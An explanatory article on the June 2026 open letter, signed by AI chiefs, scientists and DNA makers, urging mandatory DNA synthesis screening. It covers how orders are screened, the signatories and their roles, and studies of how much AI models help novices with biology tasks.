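# Why rival AI chiefs and scientists signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening

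## What the letter asked for and how DNA orders are screened

*An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* asks US lawmakers to require every company that sells made-to-order DNA or RNA to check what each customer is ordering and who the customer is, and to keep a record of the order. The signers include the heads of the competing AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with biologists, DNA manufacturers and former security officials.

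The letter came out late in the evening on June 3, 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a reprint in the trade magazine *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*. Two policy research groups, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized it. The signers address "legislators" in general, ask Congress to act in its current session, and make a separate request to the states, according to the full text in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

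### Synthetic DNA and the people who buy it

DNA is a long molecule whose sequence of four chemical units, or bases, carries the instructions for building proteins. RNA is a close relative that cells use as a working copy and that some viruses use as their genome. Biologists who wanted to study a gene once had to extract it from an organism. Now they can submit the sequence online, and a company builds the molecule and ships it. These products are called synthetic nucleic acids, and the companies that make and sell them are called providers. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces take about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) wrote after a series of workshops with industry and government.

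The main buyers are drug companies, universities, and firms that do research or manufacturing under contract. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American buyers make roughly 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases. Researchers use the material to find out what a gene does, develop vaccines, and test treatments. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a companion report the group released on June 4, counts only about 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

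A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site. The signers want the manufacturers of these machines to run the same checks as the providers.

### One order, from request to record

Suppose a researcher at a university laboratory needs the gene for an enzyme. The researcher opens an account with a provider that screens orders, and the provider confirms the email address or phone number. Under EBRC's best practices, the provider should collect at least a name, institution, address, phone number and email with the order. It should also ask whether the order contains a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Large providers receive so many orders that only software can confirm the customer's identity for each one.

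Software then compares the sequence with databases. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry body for providers that screen, search a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one general collection, such as GenBank, the US government's archive of public DNA sequences. The software also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce and searches for that protein. If the closest relatives of the enzyme gene are all harmless, the order can go to production.

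Most of the judgment in screening goes into orders that match something on the list. A match alone proves little, because many sequences that occur only in regulated organisms are benign, according to EBRC. A vaccine developer may also have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Under the IGSC's protocol, a human expert looks at the match and either accepts the order, accepts it subject to a further review of the customer, or rejects it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

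In that further review, the provider checks whether the customer is a real person, what the material is for, and whether this researcher at this institution plausibly does such work. Staff look at publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. IGSC members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to government, university, nonprofit and industrial laboratories that do legitimate research. Checking customers also accounts for most of the expense of screening. Free software can check sequences, but in a study that IFP cites, human review cost $14.04 per customer, compared with $1.18 for review with AI assistance.

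If the answers satisfy the provider, it makes and ships the DNA. If not, it should decline the order, and federal guidance encourages it to contact the FBI, whose field offices each have a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. When the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, published *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), no law required a provider to do anything about a worrying order. But IGSC members do warn one another about suspicious orders, according to Twist Bioscience, a large American provider, so that a customer turned away by one company cannot simply try the next.

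The provider then stores the order, the customer's details and the screening result. IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years, a period set in the consortium's first protocol in 2009. Government guidance in 2010 recommended the same period, which its drafters based on the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession of biological agents. The records help investigators after a crime or an attempted one. They also let a provider review a customer's orders together and prove its own diligence if something goes wrong.

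The protection screening gives depends on who is ordering. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology thought that no screening system was likely to stop a sophisticated state or group. It expected screening to help most against accidental orders and unsophisticated buyers. This limit matters less for the letter because the signers' worry about AI concerns people who lack expertise today, the group screening has the best chance of stopping.

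### How screening spread without a law

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Biologists had known for two decades how to produce the virus from a DNA copy of its genome, but they had made that copy from the natural virus. The Stony Brook team needed only the published sequence and DNA from commercial suppliers. Eckard Wimmer, one of the three, told the *New York Times* that the work was a warning. IFP estimates that the synthesis cost $300,000 then and that equivalent material would cost less than $1,000 today.

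A few companies had begun to screen orders by the mid-2000s. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* received a short fragment of smallpox DNA at a London address, and the story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed a first consortium, partly because they wanted sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and later lapsed.

The companies then argued over how thorough screening had to be. In 2009, two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed dropping human review and relying on an automated check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics called it weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. On November 19, 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated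 DNA Technologies in founding the IGSC, under a protocol that kept review by a human expert. GEN reported that the five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes at the time.

The consortium had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), while *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025) puts the number at more than 40. James Diggans works for Twist Bioscience, chairs the IGSC's board and signed the letter. A company has to show that it can screen before it may join, but EBRC found that the consortium did not require members to be retested. Membership in 2022 was therefore evidence that a company had been able to screen when it joined and had promised to keep screening.

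The government, for its part, gave advice. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for sellers of double-stranded DNA, the form that genes normally take. It revised the guidance in 2023 to cover RNA, single strands, shorter sequences and the makers of benchtop synthesizers. A White House framework of 2024 went further and told federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that attested to screening. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement by August, which had still not appeared when the letter came out. (The White House issued one on November 5, 2026, and it binds only buyers who take federal research money, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit.)

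In June 2026, no federal law required providers to screen DNA orders. Epstein and colleagues explain that federal rules on dangerous pathogens and on exports do cover certain sequences, and a provider that supplies one of these to an unauthorized customer is liable whether or not it screens. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently.

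### The signers' argument

The signers discuss biology before AI. They write that ordering DNA online has sped up vaccine development and given small teams capabilities that only major institutions used to have. But since scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA more than two decades ago, experts have also recognized ordering as a point where "a bad actor could cause outsized harm". The founding of the IGSC is evidence that the industry saw the risk too.

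The signers present AI as what has changed, stating that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They concede that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed" and base their case on the trend, which they call "hard to dispute". They conclude that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons, meaning the expertise needed to make such weapons, will "meaningfully erode". The signers imply, but don't state, that if AI makes this expertise easier to get, it becomes more important to control materials, which is what screening does.

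The signers add that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". This is logically sound, because the biological argument came first and the government had recommended screening since 2010, long before chatbots could discuss laboratory methods. Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown can accept the first half of the letter without the second and still sign. But the argument for acting quickly depends more on a person's view of AI. The signers call the need urgent "given the pace at which the underlying technology is changing", and someone who expects AI to add little to the danger has less reason to insist on a law this session.

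The signers also call screening one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures available. That is probably fair for most customers, since the large providers already screen orders and still deliver genes in about a week. It is less clear for providers. When the government consulted on its guidance in 2020, respondents complained that screening took up a growing share of the cost of making DNA, because prices kept falling while expert staff stayed expensive. Epstein and colleagues also describe the view that screening requirements are largely for show because existing oversight already keeps the relevant laboratories safe.

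The letter makes a separate argument for recordkeeping. If a dangerous order slips through, investigators can use stored records to trace the material to its buyer, even where no single sequence would have raised concern by itself. The signers add that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse", but offer no evidence for it. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars carried one, because thieves could not tell which cars had it. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but nobody can measure deterrence in the same way for synthetic DNA. Car theft is common enough to measure a change in it, whereas IFP itself notes that there are no known cases of synthetic DNA being used to build a bioweapon.

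The least developed part of the letter is its case for compulsory screening. The signers observe that many of the largest and most responsible providers already screen and keep records voluntarily, which could as easily be an argument against requiring it. IFP's companion report supplies the missing economic argument. A provider that screens pays the whole cost while the public gets the benefit, and competitors that don't screen can charge less. Voluntary screening therefore stalls. In IFP's model, screening adds almost no safety when few providers do it, and the benefit rises quickly only once more than half of them screen. IFP sets its target at 80 percent. These thresholds depend on assumptions about how an attacker would behave, so they deserve less confidence than the point about costs, which providers themselves have made in repeated requests for a level playing field.

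### The requests to Congress and the states

The signers ask Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory "this session". They applaud "the legislative efforts currently underway" but endorse no bill by name. They do not say which agency should enforce the law, who should decide what counts as a sequence of concern, how long providers should keep records, or what the penalties should be. Leaving these questions open made the letter easier to sign, but it also means that readers can't infer a signer's views on them from the signature. The industry and the government have disputed several of these questions since 2009.

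The request to the states is odder, because the signers want "a consistent national standard rather than a patchwork of conflicting laws" but suggest in the same sentence that states consider requirements of their own. The two are compatible only if every state copies the same text, and the signers propose using "existing federal and industry guidelines". The industry guidelines were clear enough, since the IGSC had updated its protocol in 2024, but the federal ones were not. Epstein and colleagues learned from talking to researchers that, with the 2024 framework rescinded, some believed the 2023 guidance still applied and others believed it no longer did.

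The signers want Congress to place obligations on the companies that make DNA and the machines that produce it. Much of the urgency comes from AI, but the letter proposes no duties for AI developers. The signers do not ask Congress to make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Microsoft test their models for dangerous biological knowledge, block certain answers, report suspicious users or delay a release.

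## Who signed and in what capacity

Eleven of the 127 people on the published list come from large AI developers: five from OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation, two each from Google and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic and Meta. Most of the others are academic scientists, founders of small biotechnology and biosecurity firms, DNA manufacturers, staff of policy groups, and former officials.

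FAI's page lists 69 main signatories and another 58 under "Additional Signatories". The main signatories are in four groups, which have headings on a test copy of the letter's website.

| Group | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 20 | Sam Altman, Patrick Collison, Sayash Kapoor |
| DNA synthesis | 10 | Emily Leproust, Jason Gammack |
| Life sciences | 19 | David Baker, Drew Endy, Tom Inglesby |
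| National security and policy | 20 | Christine Wormuth, Lawrence Lessig |
| **Main signatories** | **69** | |
| Additional signatories | 58 | Richard Ebright, Jesse Bloom |
| **Total** | **127** | |

The organizers added names after publication. An earlier test copy has 69 names and no additional signatories, a later one has 17 additional signatories, and FAI's page has 58. The main list also changed slightly. Both test copies include Piers Millett, who runs the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and the later one also includes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Neither is on FAI's page. The test copies are unofficial and may contain mistakes, so they are poor evidence of what Millett or Toner decided, but counts of the signatories could differ depending on the version used.

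Nearly two-thirds of the additional signatories hold academic posts, mostly in biology and medicine. About half the people on the main list founded or run an organization. Respected people in several fields back the request for mandatory screening, but the lists can't be used to estimate what share of any field does, because the organizers collected only the names of supporters.

### The AI companies

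| Company | People on the list and their titles | Chief executive of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, CEO and co-founder; Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer; Boaz Barak, member of technical staff. At the OpenAI Foundation: Wojciech Zaremba, head of AI resilience; Jacob Trefethen, head of life sciences and curing diseases | Altman (signed) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, CEO and co-founder | Amodei (signed) |
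| Google | Demis Hassabis, CEO of Google DeepMind; Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist of Google Cloud and vice president of Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai (not on the list) |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, CEO of Microsoft AI; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | Satya Nadella (not on the list) |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Mark Zuckerberg (not on the list) |

Altman and Amodei run entire companies. Hassabis and Suleyman also have the title of chief executive, but each runs one part of a much larger company and reports to its chief executive.

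The difference has caused the most confusion over Microsoft. Microsoft AI is a division that Satya Nadella set up in March 2024 to work on the company's assistant, Copilot, and its other consumer AI products. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) told employees that Suleyman would be the division's chief executive and an executive vice president of Microsoft, reporting to Nadella. In the same message, Nadella left company-wide AI strategy with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, who is not on the list either.

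In March 2026 Nadella and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou would take over Copilot and report directly to Nadella, so that Suleyman could concentrate on building Microsoft's own frontier models. Suleyman therefore signed the letter as the person in charge of those models, the part of Microsoft that the letter's remarks about AI concern most directly. He still ran the division in September, when Herrera (2026) interviewed him for *Fortune* in *Microsoft AI chief*.

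Microsoft's chief executive did not sign the letter. The company's two senior signatories were the head of one of its divisions and Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of the parent company.

Similarly, Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, while Sundar Pichai leads Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pushmeet Kohli works at both DeepMind and Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, so the Google signatories' roles extend slightly beyond the laboratory.

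Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, appears fourth on the list, ahead of Suleyman, but FAI's introduction mentions only the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Wang also founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. In all, the most senior AI executives of five developers signed the letter. Four of them have the title of chief executive, and two run the entire company.

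OpenAI has the most signatories. Altman, Kwon and Barak work for the company, and Barak is also a professor at Harvard. Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, and Trefethen hold posts at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Amodei is the only signatory from Anthropic. This difference probably means little, since a chief executive's signature is better evidence of a company's position than the signatures of several employees.

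The rivals already knew one another. Hassabis and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

### From AI skeptics to AI critics

The other nine people in the technology group have no post at any of the five companies. Several are investors or founders, such as Paul Graham and Geoff Ralston, who both used to run the startup investor Y Combinator, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. The more surprising signatories have spent years disagreeing with the AI companies, or with one another, about what AI is and how governments should treat it.

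Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that don't work as their sellers promise. He also co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and rejects the idea that superintelligence is imminent. Altman and Amodei have both predicted far faster change.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, is a prominent advocate of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Aviya Skowron heads policy at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that has released open models. Supporters of open models often oppose safety rules that would limit what developers may publish. The letter contains no such rule, so Lambert and Skowron could sign it without giving up anything they had argued for.

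The organizers placed Tristan Harris in the policy group. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, and has warned that competition pushes companies to release AI before they have made it safe. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025 and has criticized many proposals to regulate AI.

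GEN describes the signers as ranging from the chief executives of the major laboratories to "AI skeptics and safety organizations", and the list of names fits that description. In the Berkman Klein Center's notice *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), Ben Brooks, a signer and an affiliate of the center, says the letter "brings together some unusual bedfellows".

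These signers may disagree less about biology than their reputations suggest. All of them signed a letter that describes the erosion of knowledge barriers as a real possibility, and someone who thought that absurd would have had a good reason not to sign. Signers don't necessarily agree with every sentence, though, and Kapoor and Amodei could still differ widely on how likely it is.

### The scientists

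The "Nobel laureates" in FAI's introduction are David Baker and Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baker received it for designing new proteins and Hassabis for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Baker directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. Laboratories usually need a synthetic gene to test a protein that doesn't exist in nature, so Baker's field depends on the service that the letter proposes regulating.

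Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, helped to establish synthetic biology, the attempt to make living things as easy to engineer as machines. He has spent much of his career trying to make it easier to write DNA. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute belonged to the team that in 2010 produced the first bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. Scientists like these would be among the first to notice if screening got in the way of research.

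Others on the main list are better known for their work on biological threats. David Relman, a physician and microbiologist at Stanford, studies the microbes that live in the human body and has advised the US government on biosecurity. Tom Inglesby, also a physician, works on preparing for epidemics and directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Kevin Esvelt of MIT is known for his work on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, and for warning that published research could help someone start a pandemic. Their support for screening is less surprising, because preventing biological disasters is a large part of their work.

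The additional signatories include Jesse Bloom and Richard Ebright. Bloom, of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, studies how influenza and the virus that causes Covid-19 evolve to escape immunity. Ebright, of Rutgers University, studies how bacteria copy DNA into RNA, but is better known as a critic of experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. He co-founded Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter oversight of such work. Another co-founder, Bryce Nickels, also of Rutgers, signed the letter, as did Andrew Noymer, an epidemiologist on the group's advisory board.

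Critics like Ebright have mostly worried about established laboratories, whose staff would normally pass a customer check, so screening does little about that danger. Since they signed anyway, they seem to regard it as a sensible measure against a different problem. They signed alongside people who work on dangerous viruses, such as Alexander Bukreyev, who heads a laboratory of viral pathogenesis at the University of Texas Medical Branch. Arguments over Covid-19 and laboratory safety have badly divided these fields, so their agreement here is at least as notable as that among AI executives.

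Eleven of the 19 life sciences signatories have posts at universities or research institutes, seven come from companies, and Becky Mackelprang directs security programs at EBRC. Some of the companies, such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity and Red Queen Bio, work on biosecurity, which gives their founders a professional stake in the subject.

Martin Hellman is the most distinguished signer from outside biology and AI. He and Whitfield Diffie introduced public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, and they shared the 2015 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Hellman has also written for decades about the risk of nuclear war. His reputation adds to the letter's standing, though his expertise is not in DNA screening.

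### Former officials and policy groups

The former security officials who signed served presidents of both parties. Gerald Parker led the White House biosecurity office under Donald Trump in 2025. Christine Wormuth was Joe Biden's Secretary of the Army and now runs the nonprofit NTI. Richard Danzig was Secretary of the Navy under Bill Clinton, Kenneth Bernard advised George W. Bush on biodefense, and Andy Weber oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon under Barack Obama. Elizabeth Cameron, an additional signatory, held a White House biodefense post under Obama and Biden. No sitting member of Congress or serving federal official signed.

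On balance, the policy signers lean right. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes FAI as conservative-leaning and IFP as nonpartisan. Abigail Ball runs American Compass, a conservative group that wants government to play a larger role in the economy. Alex Tabarrok, a libertarian economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, has long argued that American drug regulation causes deaths by delaying treatments. Because he is so wary of regulation, his support is more informative than that of someone who usually favors it.

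The best-known signatory on the left is Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who briefly sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2015. No labor union or major progressive think tank is on the list. The organizers may not have minded, since Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in June 2026.

The 20 signatories in this group are also not all independent of one another. Zach Graves, Dean Ball and Josh Wentzel work for FAI, Ian Mair runs FAI Action, and Alec Stapp runs IFP, so a quarter of the group comes from the organizers and an affiliate. Two others, Claire Qureshi and Joshua Monrad, co-founded Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects.

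### The DNA makers

Signatures from DNA providers matter more than their number suggests, because the duties proposed in the letter would fall on those companies. Seven of the ten people in the DNA synthesis group work for two companies. Twist Bioscience has four, including chief executive Emily Leproust, and Ansa Biotechnologies has three, including chief executive Jason Gammack. Sridhar Govindarajan is chief technology officer of a third provider, ATUM.

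The other two people come from related businesses. Kevin Flyangolts founded Aclid, which sells screening software, and DJ Kleinbaum co-founded Emerald Cloud Lab, where scientists run experiments remotely on automated equipment.

The additional signatories include people from more providers. Jodi Barrientos, chief executive of the Austrian company Ribbon Bio, signed with a colleague. Martin Madaus, interim chief executive of Azenta Life Sciences, also signed. Azenta owns the provider GENEWIZ, a member of the IGSC, according to GENEWIZ's *Gene Synthesis Services*. John Sterrett, a bioinformatics application scientist at Integrated DNA Technologies, signed too.

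In total, six of the roughly 200 providers that IFP counts worldwide have at least one person on the list. All six had already declared that they screen. The Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* includes them among 19 companies that attested to following the 2024 federal screening framework. The signatures are good evidence that companies that already pay for screening want their competitors to do the same. They aren't evidence of how the law would be received by providers that don't screen, whose behavior it would have to change.

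### Who is absent

Nobody from xAI, Amazon or Nvidia signed, including their chief executives, Elon Musk, Andy Jassy and Jensen Huang. At Meta, Wang signed but Zuckerberg did not. No one from a Chinese AI developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba signed either, which is unsurprising because the letter asks American lawmakers to regulate sales in the United States, and it would be awkward for a Chinese company to make that request.

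The list doesn't record whom the organizers approached, so the American absences can't be read as refusals. Musk, Jassy or Huang may have declined, left an invitation unanswered, or never received one. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it would be a less obvious choice than a company known for its chatbot. The organizers may have thought a senior AI executive was enough in place of Zuckerberg, Nadella or Pichai. A missing name also doesn't show that a company opposes mandatory screening.

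In the DNA industry, the lack of a signature from a company's head does not mean the company opposes compulsory screening. The head of Integrated DNA Technologies did not sign, and Sterrett's job there does not involve speaking for the company. Yet Integrated DNA Technologies endorsed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would make screening compulsory, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, one of its sponsors. So did Ginkgo Bioworks, a large biotechnology company with nobody on the list. In January 2026, Integrated DNA Technologies, which belongs to the Danaher group, also agreed to offer its customers DNA from Ansa, a signer's company, the University of Iowa Research Park (2026) reported.

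Nobody from GenScript signed, which is harder to interpret. The company helped to found the IGSC in 2009, and its American subsidiary attested to the 2024 framework, so it has long supported screening publicly. In 2025 the House committee on China wrote to the directors of the FBI and national intelligence to renew its concerns about GenScript, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). Organizers or company executives might have decided that GenScript's name would not help with Congress, but no evidence connects the committee's concerns to the company's absence.

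Of the five companies that founded the IGSC, only DNA2.0, now called ATUM, has an officer among the main signatories. GeneArt now belongs to Thermo Fisher and Blue Heron to Eurofins, and neither parent company has anyone on the list.

### What a signature commits a company to

The signers are individuals, and they declare that "the undersigned support mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening". This is an opinion about what the law should be. The letter contains no promise about what they or their employers will do, so a signature does not oblige OpenAI or Microsoft to endorse or lobby for a particular bill, change a model, or stop doing business with a provider that doesn't screen.

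FAI's page prints a title below each name. It doesn't say that people signed on behalf of their employers, nor does it include the note, common on open letters, that affiliations are for identification only. At least two signers have described signing as their own act. Wormuth, NTI's president, wrote "I signed an open letter" in a statement on NTI's website, and Gammack used similar words about himself "and others" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. NTI separately endorsed the Senate bill in the organization's name, with a supporting statement from a different executive.

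How much a signature constrains a company depends on the signer's job. The letter has no legal force, but if OpenAI lobbied against mandatory screening, journalists and lawmakers could cite Altman's signature, and the company would have trouble explaining the inconsistency. This political constraint is weaker for Microsoft and Google, where Nadella or Pichai could take another view without contradicting anything they had signed. A signature from an employee such as Barak or Sterrett hardly constrains the employer and is best read as a personal opinion.

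Other commitments in this field have gone further. In 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published a statement that included pledges about their own conduct, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen. It had 131 signatories when The Decoder reported on it. An outsider with access to a laboratory's purchase records could check whether its head had kept that promise. Similarly, a provider that attested to the 2024 federal framework was making a claim about its own screening. By that measure, GenScript, which is not among the letter's signatories, has made a more specific public commitment on DNA screening than any AI company made by having its chief executive sign.

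Unlike the AI executives, the DNA executives asked Congress to put binding duties on their own companies. Gammack has since gone beyond the letter and called for audits and real penalties. Signing the same letter does not commit the other 126 signers to those positions.

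## What experiments show about AI and the knowledge barrier

The signers' other factual claim, that AI may erode the knowledge barrier to biological weapons, is harder to test. The best AI models outscore virologists on a written test about laboratory problems, even on questions from the virologists' own specialties. People without training also do far better on biology tasks at a computer when they use AI. But in the largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, AI did not significantly increase the number of participants who completed the work.

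### Virologists against AI models

The claim about virologists matches the results of the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, released in 2025. They created it with colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Earlier tests had shown that models knew much textbook biology. The researchers wanted to test whether models could also give practical help, so they consulted virologists and wrote questions that a web search would not easily answer. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause, according to Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. In the version that the American developer Reflection AI used, 172 of the 279 questions also depend on an image, according to the company's *Beam Model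 Technical Report* (2026).

The researchers scored each virologist on questions from the areas of expertise that person had named. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent. On the questions matched to each virologist's specialty, o3 outscored 94 percent of them, so the signers' claim is accurate as worded.

The test's format helps explain the low human score. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they couldn't use AI or ask a colleague. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally seek such help, then look at the cells again and run further checks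 over several days. The test measures only the advice an expert working alone can give in half an hour from a written description.

By February 2026 models had improved enough to outperform experts on most biology tests of this kind, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the best models up to 90 percent ahead of experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Experts still lead on some tests, such as ProtocolQA, which asks how to correct faulty laboratory instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored below the expert level of 54 percent on that test in 2026.

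A written test can't show what happens when someone acts on the answer. Whoever wrote the question has already noticed the problem and picked out the relevant details, which a beginner may be unable to do. A beginner also has to judge whether the advice is right and carry it out by hand. Tom Inglesby, who later signed the letter, told Chow that AI would allow many more people with much less training to work with viruses. His prediction may turn out to be true, but the researchers had tested only models and experts, not beginners.

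### Beginners at a computer

To measure uplift, researchers give similar people the same task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices this way on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between AI and ordinary web search from task to task. The other 47 had technical training and could program. Most of them completed a single longer task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding work.

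AI raised the novices' accuracy roughly three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

Some of the novices took the Virology Capabilities Test, which allows a comparison with experts and models.

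| Who took the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with web search only | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Virologists in their own fields | 22.1% | Chow |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 26.9% | Chow |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | Chow |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | Chow |
| o3 | 43.8% | Chow |

Novices with AI outscored the virologists but did worse than some of the models they were using. They had access to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and would probably have scored higher by copying either model's answers.

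The advantage disappeared in one long design task, for which the researchers gave both groups the most important published paper. The novices with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving out the paper removed the hardest part of the task, which was finding the right source. But they accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is weak evidence for any explanation.

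SecureBio helped create both the virology test and this study, and Alexandr Wang, one of the signers, founded Scale AI. It is therefore useful that AISI, a government body with no part in the letter, found much the same thing. It asked non-experts to write plans for a virology experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

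Studies of earlier models had found a smaller effect. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, and the teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several trials and cites an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic reported a year after the RAND study. The exercises differed, so their results aren't directly comparable, but newer models seem to give more help with work on paper.

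### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the most important laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 153 participants were undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use AI. The AI group could use the newest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

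The participants worked independently for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, a gap of one person is not statistically significant. The P value was 0.759, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference significant.

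AI does seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

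Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having moderately reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Larger effects on a typical task are unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

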